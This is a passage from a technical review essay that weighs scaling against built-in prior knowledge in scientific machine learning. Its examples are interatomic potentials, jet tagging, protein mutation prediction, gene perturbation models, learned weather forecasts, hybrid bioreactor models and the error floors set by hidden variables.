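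Energy conservation is harder to learn than rotation for a different reason. A network can obtain forces by predicting the energy and differentiating it. Such forces are conservative, so if the atoms move around a loop and return to where they started, the total work is zero. A network can also output the forces directly, which makes it two to three times as fast. But directly predicted forces may not be the slope of any energy at all, and in a simulation the molecule can then gain or lose energy from nowhere. For the forces to come from an energy, they must satisfy

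$$\frac{\partial F_a}{\partial x_b}=\frac{\partial F_b}{\partial x_a}$$

for every pair of coordinates $a$ and $b$. A structure of 30 atoms has 4,005 such pairs. There is no simple way to teach this condition with transformed copies, and checking it directly during training costs too much, so a direct-force network has to pick it up from similar structures in the data.

Developers train a model to predict forces directly for a long first phase, then switch to computing forces as derivatives of the energy for a short second one. Bigi and colleagues recommend this because models that predict forces directly often do worse in applications, even when their test errors are equal or lower. Qu and colleagues also predicted forces directly when they tested the encodings, but they list energy conservation among the properties the architecture should enforce. In simulations of large molecules with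 their energy-conserving version, the total energy drifted by only 0.004 meV per atom per picosecond.

With these other constraints in place, Bigi and colleagues found that networks without rotational symmetry can match equivariant ones. Their largest, with 730 million parameters, scored 0.924 on a standard measure of how well a model identifies stable crystals, against 0.925 for eSEN, and it predicted heat conduction in crystals more accurately. A smaller network with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven parts of a molecular benchmark, but eSEN had lower force errors on two of them, including water. The smaller network needed three times as many passes over the data as eSEN, but each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate from the networks' speeds that the total was about the same.

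A model with nearly exact symmetry can still behave differently from one with exact symmetry. At low temperature, one of titanium's crystal structures is symmetrical but unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. An equivariant model predicts forces that cancel exactly, so a search for the lowest energy that starts at this structure stays there. Small asymmetries in the unconstrained model's predictions moved the crystal away from this structure, and it settled into a stable one. This helped here, but such asymmetries can also cause problems for software that sorts crystals by symmetry. Of about 257,000 crystals, 70 per cent kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 ångströms when forces were derived from the energy, compared with only 16 per cent when the network predicted forces directly.

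The symmetry can also go into the training objective. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, did this with TransIP, a general-purpose transformer. Let $f(m)$ be the network's internal description of a molecule $m$, and $g$ a random rotation. A small second network $\mathcal T$ tries to predict how the description changes when the molecule turns, and training adds the penalty

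$$\big\|f(g\,m)-\mathcal T\big(g,f(m)\big)\big\|^2$$

TransIP's training objective requires its description of a system to change predictably when the system is rotated. With a million training examples, its force error was 255 meV per ångström, compared with 600 for the same transformer trained only with random rotations. On 4 million examples and a short training run, going from 14 million to 302 million parameters cut TransIP's force error from 147 to 58 but raised the other transformer's from 180 to 485. In this comparison, extra parameters increased the error unless the training objective contained some knowledge of the symmetry, though longer training might have changed that.

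After a longer run, the largest TransIP had an energy error of 1.60 meV per atom, lower than the small eSEN's (1.89 for the energy-conserving variant) but higher than the medium eSEN's (1.32). Its force error of 14.7 was more than twice the medium eSEN's 6.8. Elhag and colleagues also added distance features for these runs, which restored some of the geometry that the approach was meant to leave out.

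### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each team removed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared whole architectures, only one of which lacked rotational symmetry. Qu and colleagues left rotational symmetry out of every version and removed angles and distances, which are smaller aids. Their experiment therefore shows that a network without built-in rotational symmetry eventually stops needing those aids, but it does not compare that network with one that has it.

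They make such a comparison separately, but its results only partly support their conclusion that scale should come before inductive bias. On the 102 million examples, the direct-force AllScAIP with 85 million parameters had a lower overall energy error than the medium eSEN (0.64 against 0.84) but a higher force error (5.24 against 4.76). The energy advantage comes from biomolecules and electrolytes. On neutral organic molecules, which are closest to the ones Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used, eSEN was better at both energies (0.59 against 0.72) and forces (5.63 against 6.29). Since eSEN only passes messages between neighbours, AllScAIP's advantage on large and charged systems probably comes more from its global attention than from its lack of built-in symmetry. An equivariant network with global attention would be the natural way to test this.

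Training length matters too. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh made one pass over 34 million examples, while Qu and colleagues made ten passes over 102 million, processing 30 times as many examples in total. Bigi and colleagues say their networks need more passes because they have to infer the symmetry from the data. After a single pass, an unconstrained network may still be learning the symmetry. However, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also did a run with 100 passes, which makes it unlikely that training length explains the whole difference, although that run used far fewer examples.

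The sizes tested also overlap less than they seem to. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested only networks that one graphics processor could hold, which limited the unconstrained network to 79 million parameters and eSEN to 3.7 million. Bigi and colleagues' networks are several times larger than any in those fits. Parameter count is also a poor way to compare these networks. Bigi and colleagues added many of their parameters to the parts of the network that process atoms, where they add almost no computation because a structure has 30 to 50 times as many pairs of neighbours as atoms.

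Finally, the teams measured success differently. A scaling law in training computation favours the network that learns fastest. A chemist who downloads a finished model cares more about accuracy at a given simulation speed, and by that measure Bigi and colleagues' networks did very well. The weak form of the substitution claim looks right for rotational symmetry, since large networks have matched equivariant ones on several benchmarks. Whether they need less computation overall depends on how much a team uses for training compared with running simulations. These results don't extend to translations, the ordering of atoms or energy conservation, because the successful models still build those in.

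### Accurate forces and wrong simulations

All the comparisons so far rely mainly on errors in energy and force. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) proves that these errors can be tiny even when a simulation gives the wrong answer.

A simulation at a fixed temperature should reach each arrangement $x$ of the atoms with a probability proportional to $e^{-V(x)/kT}$, where $V$ is the true energy and $kT$ is a measure of thermal energy. Chemists compute quantities such as free energies from this equilibrium distribution. Test errors are averages over typical arrangements, so a model can be badly wrong about very improbable ones without much effect on its score.

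Suppose, for example, that some group of arrangements of 100 atoms has a true probability of $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion. A learned potential gives the exact energy of every other arrangement but makes the energy of this group too low by $60\,kT$, or $0.6\,kT$ per atom. The root-mean-square energy error is $60\,e^{-15}\,kT$, or about $0.00002\,kT$, and no realistic test set would contain an affected arrangement. But this error multiplies the group's weight by $e^{60}$, making the group $e^{30}$ times as probable as all other arrangements together. At equilibrium, the simulated atoms would spend practically all their time in these arrangements.

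Ananth and Yue prove this with a smooth potential, so the average force error is also tiny. As the number of atoms grows, both errors can shrink exponentially while the simulated distribution becomes almost completely different from the true one. Ananth and Yue also describe a failure in which the learned equilibrium is correct but the simulation takes exponentially long to reach it. This can happen even when the model fits every training example perfectly and the simulation starts from one of them, because the learned potential can have a small trap around each example.

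Built-in knowledge only partly protects against the wrong equilibrium. The potentials in these proofs all conserve energy, and under some further assumptions, the wrong equilibrium can also occur in models that use only local information and whose predicted energy doesn't change when the system is rotated or identical atoms are relabelled. For example, a model might slightly underestimate the energy of a competing crystal structure. The error per atom stays the same as the system grows, but the total error adds up and eventually favours the wrong crystal. Accuracy on typical arrangements, together with a limit on how far the model can underestimate the energy anywhere, would guarantee the right equilibrium, but neither ordinary training nor symmetry provides that limit.

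These are worst-case results. Ananth and Yue constructed the faulty potentials by hand, and they stress that the theorems do not show that any particular model fails or how often training produces such faults. There is some evidence that good models lack such faults. Qu and colleagues simulated 39 liquids with AllScAIP, and the densities and heats of vaporisation agreed well with experiment. But those are averages over many atoms, and Ananth and Yue point out that a few such averages can agree even when the underlying distributions differ substantially.

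## Raw data against expert knowledge in physics, biology, weather and engineering

Other areas have fewer controlled comparisons than force-field research, but those comparisons cover more kinds of knowledge, from formulas for combining measurements to lists of genes that work together.

### Particle collisions: raw momenta or invariant masses

The rare particles that physicists look for at a collider decay almost at once, so physicists infer them from the debris. Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, tested whether a network needs expert help to do this. They simulated 11 million collisions. In about half, a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson decays through a chain of other particles. In the rest, a pair of top quarks leaves the same kinds of debris.

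Each simulated collision yields 21 measurements, mostly momenta and directions. Physicists usually combine these into invariant masses. If particle $A$ decays into $B$ and $C$, then in units where the speed of light is 1,

$$m_A^2=(E_B+E_C)^2-|p_B+p_C|^2$$

where $E$ is energy and $p$ is momentum. If the collision really contained an $A$, the result is close to the known or assumed mass of $A$. Baldi and colleagues calculated seven such masses and trained networks with and without them. Their main score is the AUC, the chance that a network rates a random Higgs collision above a random top-quark collision. Guessing gives 0.5.

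| Network | 21 measurements | 7 masses | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 300 neurons | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| One hidden layer, 10,000 neurons | 0.790 | 0.789 | 0.841 |
| Five layers, 300 neurons each | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The deep network does better on raw measurements than either shallow network does with the masses that physicists calculate, and adding the masses barely improves it. The masses alone give only 0.800, so they leave out information that the raw measurements contain. These results fit the strong form of the substitution claim. In a search with 100 Higgs collisions among about 1,000 others, the expected significance would rise from 3.7 standard deviations with the small shallow network on all inputs to 4.9 with the deep network on raw inputs. Physicists conventionally require five before they announce a discovery.

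But the number of parameters explains little of this improvement. With all 28 inputs, the wide shallow network has 300,001 parameters and the deep one 279,901. A shallow network with a tenth as many neurons scores the same 0.841 as the wide one. The improvement came from depth, which lets later layers build on combinations that earlier layers compute.

On a second task, involving hypothetical particles that escape the detector, Baldi and colleagues found that depth helped much less. The small shallow network scored 0.867 on raw measurements and the deep one 0.872. Even the shallow network scored slightly lower with the features physicists had designed for this task than with the raw measurements, so the deep network had little expert knowledge to replace.

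In both tasks, the training examples came from a simulator written by physicists. The networks worked without the formula for invariant mass, but the simulator used the physics behind that formula to generate every collision they learned from.

### Jets: symmetry lowers the floor

More recent work in particle physics concerns jets, the narrow sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce. Models called jet taggers identify what started a jet. The relevant prior knowledge is Lorentz symmetry, the principle from special relativity that the laws of physics stay the same when the frame of reference is rotated or moves at a constant velocity. Invariant masses, for example, do not change in either case.

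Favaro, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers*, trained a standard transformer and several symmetry-aware (equivariant) ones at up to five sizes, the largest with over 40 million parameters. Each training run went through about 100 million jets roughly five times. The beam and the fixed shape of a real detector break the symmetry, so the equivariant networks also receive reference directions that let them learn the exceptions. Favaro and colleagues fitted a scaling law for parameters, $L_\infty+B/N^{\beta}$, to each architecture. The table compares the standard transformer with L-GATr-slim, the best equivariant network.

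| Task | Floor $L_\infty$, standard / equivariant | Exponent $\beta$, standard / equivariant |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarks against ordinary jets | 0.2335 / 0.2196 | 0.39 / 0.42 |
| Ten kinds of jet | 0.4030 / 0.3706 | 0.70 / 0.55 |
| Jet flavour (which quark) | 0.4203 / 0.4198 | 0.50 / 0.46 |

Built-in symmetry changed the constant factor for colliding objects and the exponent for molecules. For jets, it mainly changes the floor. If the fits hold, no standard transformer trained on these jets would match a large equivariant one on the first two tasks, however many parameters it had. The standard network's higher exponent on the ten-way task is no advantage, because it only means that the network reaches its worse floor sooner. These floors are for a fixed dataset, however, and more jets could lower them.

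Building symmetry into a network makes almost no difference to flavour tagging. Particles containing a bottom quark typically travel a few millimetres before they decay, so the best clue is a track that misses the collision point. Physicists calculate the distance by which each track misses, along with its uncertainty, and give both to every network, which leaves little geometry for a symmetry to simplify. Flavour tagging is also among the tasks on which physicists have scaled up furthest. *Predict before you train* (2026) mentions a classifier with 86 million parameters, trained on 7.7 billion jets, from ATLAS, one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider.

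How much would more data help? Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, studied the ten-way task with a transformer that has no built-in Lorentz symmetry. For a single pass over $D$ jets they found

$$L(N,D)=0.32+\frac{11.27}{N^{0.44}}+\frac{7.22}{D^{0.22}}$$

With 100 million training jets, increasing a model from 10 million to 100 million parameters lowers the loss by only 0.006. Increasing the number of jets from 100 million to a billion lowers it by 0.05, about eight times as much. When Vigl and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of jets, all models large enough to overfit reached about the same best loss, regardless of size.

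Adding particle types and track displacements to the input momenta and directions lowered the floor, but the exponent for data stayed between 0.21 and 0.26.

The exact exponents are somewhat uncertain. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) shows that the best learning rate and batch size change systematically with the training budget, but Vigl and colleagues used the same settings for every size. Favaro and colleagues lowered the learning rate for wider networks and checked that their settings were close to the best.

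A smaller benchmark, with 1.2 million training jets, gives a rough measure of how much performance a tagger loses without the symmetry. One of its scores is how many ordinary jets a tagger rejects for each one it wrongly accepts, when it is set to catch 30 per cent of top quarks. In the results that Favaro and colleagues collect, a standard transformer with 2 million parameters scores 1,613 and an equivariant one of the same size scores 2,264. But ParT, which receives some invariant quantities without enforcing the full symmetry, improves from 1,602 to 2,766 after pretraining on another 100 million jets, overtaking equivariant networks trained only on the small dataset.

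Equivariant networks benefit from pretraining too. A version of L-GATr-slim with 48 million parameters reaches 3,062 after pretraining on the same 100 million jets. OmniLearned-L, a general network with 423 million parameters, reaches 3,486 after pretraining on about a billion jets. When both are set to identify half of the top quarks, they tie at about 690. So a general network can match or beat an equivariant one, but this one used nearly nine times as many parameters and about ten times as much data. Nobody has published a result on this benchmark for the equivariant network pretrained on a billion jets.

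### Proteins: when larger models predict mutations less well

Biologists usually predict whether a mutation will break a protein by comparing related sequences from other organisms, aligned so that corresponding positions share a column. If nearly every relative has the same amino acid in a column, a change there is probably harmful. The alignment supplies a lot of prior knowledge because it narrows millions of proteins down to the few thousand that matter for this one.

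Protein language models do without it. In training, they see hundreds of millions of separate sequences and learn to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. To score a mutation, a modeller compares the probabilities that the model gives the two versions:

$$\text{score}=\log p(\text{mutant})-\log p(\text{original})$$

The model has never been given a measurement of what any mutation does. It has to infer the protein's relatives, or something equivalent, from one sequence.

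*A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that ESM-1v, an early model of this kind, performed about as well as DeepSequence, which needs an alignment and a separate training run for every protein. But MSA Transformer, a language model that reads alignments, did better than ESM-1v.

Larger models have not clearly removed the need for prior knowledge about proteins. The standard test is ProteinGym, a collection of 217 laboratory experiments that each measured the effects of many mutations in one protein. The score is the average rank correlation between prediction and measurement, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. On ProteinGym's public leaderboard, the language model ESM2 scores 0.414 with 650 million parameters and slightly lower, 0.401, with 15 billion. GEMME, a small method that uses an alignment of related protein sequences and no neural network,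 scores higher than both, at 0.455.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*. The score is useful only if the model is moderately confident in the original sequence. If the model gives that sequence an extremely high probability, almost every mutation looks equally bad, and if the probability is extremely low, almost every mutation looks equally acceptable. Larger models tend to give natural sequences higher probabilities, which pushes more proteins past the useful range. Getting better at predicting sequences, the task they are trained on, then stops helping them predict fitness.

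More sequences do not reliably help either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compared 14 models trained the same way on yearly releases of the same sequence database, from 2011 to 2024. Their ProteinGym scores rose and fell from year to year without improving steadily. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that ESM2 models with 650 million parameters or more already predict mutations well from their middle layers and gain little from the remaining ones.

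*ProtLingo* (2026), however, compared models under the same conditions and found that larger ones generally scored best. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) challenges the view that models trained on sequences alone are inherently limited. It combines what several ESM models have learned into one model through further training, and reports high accuracy without alignments or structures. If that holds up widely, raw sequences contain more information than the usual score extracts. The improvement came from changing the training method, though, rather than from adding parameters.

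### Gene perturbations: linear models and long arguments

Biologists can turn a gene's activity up or down in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many genes, combinations and cell types to test them all, so biologists want to predict the results. Single-cell foundation models are large networks pretrained on gene activity in millions of cells, mostly undisturbed ones. Researchers hope these models learn how genes relate to one another from the data, so that people don't have to supply that knowledge.

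Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with very simple rivals. The first task used 100 single genes and 124 pairs that an earlier laboratory study had activated. The networks trained on all the singles and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The rival adds up the two single effects:

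$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_0$$

Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the gene activities after each single change, and $y_0$ is the activity in untreated cells. This formula has no trained parameters and uses no data from the pairs. Every network had a substantially larger error.

Addition is nearly right for most pairs, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the networks could identify the exceptions. They found 5,035 cases in which a gene's response differed from the sum by more than chance would explain. None of the networks identified these cases better than a model that always predicts no change.

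The second task was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that was not perturbed in the training data. None of the networks consistently beat the average of the training perturbations, or a linear model that describes each gene by ten numbers. The best approach was the same linear model, using numbers for the perturbed genes that came from perturbation experiments in another cell line. Those perturbation data helped more than a large atlas of unperturbed cells.

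Several teams objected to the way this test measured error. Most genes hardly respond to a perturbation, so a model can get a low average error by predicting almost no change. Miller and colleagues' *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* checked 13 measures of error on 14 datasets, using controls that a good measure should tell apart. Common measures such as squared error often distinguished these controls poorly. On the better measures, deep networks beat predicting the average, predicting no change and the linear models, and sometimes also beat the additive prediction for pairs of perturbations.

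This is a serious objection, but researchers still disagree even with better measures. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) found another fault in the evaluations. Many methods predict one profile per perturbation, which the evaluation software copies to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6 without adding any information. After accounting for this, Panagopoulos and colleagues got the best overall results on six datasets from a random forest that uses Gene Ontology, a database of what biologists know about each gene's function.

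Beating an average does not show that a model can replace prior knowledge. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison with prior knowledge. They gave gene descriptions from many sources to the same simple predictor, which averages the measured effects of the genes with the most similar descriptions. They evaluated more than 600 models in total.

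The ten best descriptions all came from prior knowledge, such as networks of known protein interactions and written summaries of gene functions. In one cell line, the best one closed 77 per cent of the gap between predicting the average and the estimated limit set by experimental error. Scale helped the models that learn only from gene activity. In one family, the version with 100 million parameters did better than those with 3 million and 10 million, and clearly beat a simple statistical summary of untreated cells. But it still did worse than all ten knowledge-based descriptions.

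The type of test also matters a great deal. In *How Far Can Linear Go?*, Sharma and Zelezniak (2026) reversed the task by predicting, from the resulting cells, which of 1,157 genes had been turned down. They compared their linear method with ExPert, a deep network. The table shows how often each method had the right gene among its top ten guesses.

| What is new in the test | ExPert (deep) | Linear method |
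|---|---|---|
| Cell line | 0.426 | 0.539 |
| Donor | 0.258 | 0.381 |
| Condition, same donor seen in training | 0.752 | 0.442 |

The deep network wins easily when its training data include cells from the same person, but loses otherwise. A benchmark that combined the three kinds of test would put it slightly ahead overall and hide its worse performance on unfamiliar cells.

Sharma and Zelezniak also found that gene databases hardly help when a gene's effect is known in some cell lines and the task is to predict it in another. On four cell lines, their linear method reaches a correlation of 0.47 using gene activity alone, while a much larger general model with six kinds of outside knowledge reaches 0.48. Measurements of the same gene in other cell lines apparently provide most of the information the databases would add.

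An open competition in 2025 had similar results. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, and almost all models had a higher average error than the baseline, though many did better than it on other measures. The winning team combined a pretrained network with ordinary statistics from the training set, such as how often each gene responds. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task, in which teams must predict responses in six cell lines from undisturbed cells alone.

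### Weather: learned forecasts from physically reconstructed data

Weather forecasting is the clearest success for models without physical equations. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move, step by step. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) presents GraphCast, a model that contains none of those equations. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Repeating this step on its own output, for forty steps in total, produces a ten-day forecast.

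GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, fewer than the largest jet taggers. Its training data cover 39 years, or about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals, each with about 236 million numbers. Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. GraphCast had the lower error on 90 per cent of them. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

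Some of the advantage comes from scoring forecasts by squared error. Suppose a storm will bring 10 millimetres of rain to one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, so 100 on average. A forecast of 5 millimetres in both towns always scores 50, although neither town will get that amount. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to blur its longer-range forecasts.

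Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, avoided this with GenCast, which generates many sharp forecasts to represent the uncertainty. They scored the whole set against ECMWF's own collection of forecasts, and GenCast did better on 97 per cent of 1,320 combinations. So blurring does not explain the success of learned forecasts in general. (These scores average over ordinary weather, and unprecedented extremes are another matter.)

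GraphCast and GenCast still depend on physics, however, because they trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running a physics-based model and repeatedly correcting it with observations. Over an ocean with few instruments, much of this training data is the physics-based model's estimate. GraphCast and GenCast also start their forecasts from such a reconstruction. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) presents Aardvark, which starts from observations instead. Aardvark beat the main US forecast on many variables at a coarse resolution, but its training still relied on ERA5.

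Hybrid models keep trusted equations and learn the rest from data. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) describes NeuralGCM, which solves the equations for large-scale flow and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as clouds. The equations gave it no clear lead in forecasts of one to ten days, where it was competitive with purely learned models. But they helped it simulate several decades of climate realistically when it was given the sea temperatures.

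Forecasters have acted on these results. In February 2025, ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, as an operational service alongside its physics-based model.

### Engineering: little data and a few trusted equations

Engineers often have the opposite problem from weather forecasters, because each new plant or machine comes with few records. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, studied a simulated tank in which microbes grow while sugar solution flows in. The old example is still useful because the division of knowledge is so clear. Part of the process is bookkeeping:

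$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\mu X-\frac FV X,\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=-k\mu X+\frac FV(S_{\text{in}}-S),\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=F$$

Here $X$ is the concentration of microbes, $S$ that of sugar and $V$ the volume. Solution with sugar concentration $S_{\text{in}}$ flows in at the rate $F$, and $k$ is the sugar used per unit of growth. These equations are well established, but engineers usually cannot derive the growth rate $\mu$, which depends on the conditions in the tank.

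A black-box network predicts the next concentrations directly, so it has to learn from examples how much the added liquid dilutes the microbes at every feed rate. The mixed model uses a network only for $\mu$ and passes the result through the equations. Since nobody measures $\mu$, the network learns from errors in the predicted concentrations, traced back through the equations. Psichogios and Ungar found that the mixed model needed significantly fewer training examples and was much more accurate, both between and beyond the conditions it had seen.

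A third option, the physics-informed network, predicts the concentrations directly and is penalized in training whenever they violate the equations. Putting the knowledge in the penalty can make the network harder to train. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) showed that such networks can fail on fairly simple problems, such as a pattern carried along by a fast flow. The networks were large enough to represent the solution, but the penalty made the training problem so hard that gradient descent did not find it. Starting with a slow flow and gradually speeding it up cut the error by a factor of ten or more.

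Building in prior knowledge also helps in modeling turbulence. Most engineering simulations cannot follow every small eddy, so they need a formula, called a closure, for the eddies' average effect. *Machine learning strategies for systems with invariance properties* (Ling, Jones and Templeton, 2016) compared two ways to train a closure so that its predictions would not depend on the orientation of the axes. One used inputs that do not change under rotation, and the other trained on many rotated copies of the raw inputs. The invariant inputs gave better accuracy with much less computation.

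The comparisons behind claims of success for learned models in this area need a close look. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, examined 76 articles that reported that a learned model beat a standard numerical method. In 60 of them, the standard method was weak or ran at needlessly high accuracy, which made it look slow.

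### Where leaving knowledge out has worked

| Field and task | Knowledge omitted | Data available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, heavy Higgs | Invariant masses | 11 million simulated collisions | Deep network does better without them than shallow ones with them |
| Jets, top quarks | Lorentz symmetry | 100 million to a billion jets | Symmetry wins on equal data, and a far larger general model catches up |
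| Jets, flavour | Lorentz symmetry | About 100 million jets | No real difference |
| Proteins, mutations | Alignments | Hundreds of millions of sequences, no measured effects | Early parity, then larger models stop improving |
| Cells, untested genes | Known gene functions and interactions | Millions of cells, at most a few thousand perturbations | Models with the knowledge lead |
| Weather, up to 15 days | Equations of motion | About 40 years of reconstructed states | Learned models lead on standard scores |
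| Bioreactor | Conservation of material | A few runs | Mixed model wins |

General models have done best where the training data contain many examples of what they have to predict and the test cases resemble those examples. GraphCast trains on weather to predict weather, whereas single-cell foundation models mostly train on undisturbed cells to predict disturbed ones. The number of cells is also a poor measure of how much these models can learn about disturbances, because a hundred cells with the same gene turned down are closer to one example than to a hundred. For the same reason, ExPert does well on a donor in its training data and badly on a new one.

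Jets are a partial exception. A standard transformer trained on a hundred million examples of exactly the right kind still did not match an equivariant one, and the fitted floors imply that extra parameters would not have changed this. Even plentiful data can be insufficient when the missing knowledge is a continuous symmetry that applies to every example.

Weather is only an apparent exception in the other direction. Its dataset of 57,000 states is small by the standards of this field, but each state covers about a million points on the globe, and GraphCast applies the same weights at all of them, much as convolution does across an image. The built-in assumption that air obeys the same rules everywhere therefore lets GraphCast get a very large number of local examples from each state.

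## What added parameters cannot supply

In most of the comparisons so far, the training data contained the information a model needed, and the question was how many parameters and examples the model required to extract it. Sometimes the data lack that information, and then more parameters cannot help. But it is easy to misjudge whether the information is missing.

### The floor that a hidden variable sets

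Suppose an outcome is $Y=X+H$. The model receives $X$, but nobody has measured $H$. The two are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. A model of any size computes some function $f(X)$, so its mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(X-f(X))^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-f(X))H\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[H^2\big]$$

The middle term is zero because $H$ is independent of $X$ and averages zero. The last term is the variance of $H$, which is 1. The first term cannot be negative, so no model can have an error below 1. The simple rule $f(X)=X$ has an error of exactly 1.

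Now give the model a proxy $P$, a measured quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 that has a correlation of 0.8 with $H$ and none with $X$. If all these variables are jointly normal, then

$$H=0.8\,P+0.6\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ has variance 1 and is independent of the inputs. The best prediction is $X+0.8P$, and the error that remains is $0.6^2=0.36$. Ten such proxies with independent errors would lower the floor to about 0.05. Extra measurements lower the floor, and extra parameters do not.

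The correlation determines the floor only because the variables are normal. Suppose instead that the proxy is the cube of $H$, rescaled. Its correlation with $H$ is 0.77, so a straight-line model leaves 40 per cent of the variance of $H$ unexplained. A flexible model can learn to take the cube root and recover $H$ exactly, so a larger model sometimes removes an apparent floor.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the two sources of error for any set of inputs $X$ and any trained model $\hat f$:

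$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among cases that have identical inputs. Scaling can reduce only learning error, which is the distance between the model's prediction and the average outcome of those cases.

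A hidden variable does not by itself refute the substitution claim, because the claim compares models that have the same information, and an expert with the same inputs faces the same error floor. But an expert who knows that $H$ matters can go and measure it, and no number of parameters replaces that prior knowledge.

### When the past reveals what nobody measured

Hidden variables often leave traces in earlier measurements. The pendulum's velocity is one example. Suppose a sensor records only the angle. For small swings, two successive angles are enough to predict the next:

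$$\theta_{\text{next}}=2a\,\theta-\theta_{\text{previous}}$$

Here $a$ is the same 0.996 as in the expert's formula, and the velocity no longer appears. A hidden arm length can also be recovered, because three successive angles determine $a$ (unless the middle one is zero), and $a$ determines the length.

Floris Takens proved in 1981 that something similar holds very generally. If a system's state has $m$ dimensions, then a list of $2m+1$ successive measurements of almost any single quantity $y$,

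$$\big(y_t,\;y_{t-1},\;\dots,\;y_{t-2m}\big),$$

is an embedding of the state. This means that different states always give different lists and that the correspondence is smooth in both directions. The list therefore determines the next measurement. The pendulum has two dimensions, so five measurements are guaranteed to be enough, although two angles will do.

The theorem has conditions, and the pendulum can violate each of them:

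- The system must follow a fixed rule without outside interference. If someone nudges the arm at random, past angles contain no trace of the next nudge.
- The state must stay within a bounded region, which rules out an arm that keeps spinning faster.
- The measured quantity must not hide a symmetry. The height of the arm's tip is the same for a swing and its mirror image, so no record of heights shows which side the arm is on.
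- The timing must not match the motion. This arm takes about 1.16 seconds per small swing, and a camera that took one picture every 1.16 seconds would record the same angle for ever.

The theorem also assumes exact measurements. With an error of 0.1 degrees in each angle, the velocity calculated from two neighbouring frames is off by about 8.5 degrees per second, so in practice a model needs a longer history to average out the noise. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists but does not give the number of examples needed to learn it.

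Within these limits, Takens's theorem supports the substitution claim, because nobody has to know what the hidden variables are. But the substitute coordinates have no physical labels. The current and previous angles describe the state completely, and so do their sum and difference, or any other pair that one can smoothly convert into them and back. Nothing in the recordings identifies one of these pairs as angle and velocity. Someone who already knows that velocity is the change in angle per unit of time can calculate it, but the theorem does not require that knowledge.

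### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Human lives are a harder test, because much of what shapes them is missing from earlier records. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge. Its data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, and covered 4,242 families with 12,942 variables each, from the child's birth to age nine. The 160 teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship (whether the household went without necessities). They could train their models on the outcomes of half the families.

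The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the training average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They only somewhat outperformed a baseline that used four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the same outcome or a close equivalent at age nine. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best predictions were to the actual outcomes.

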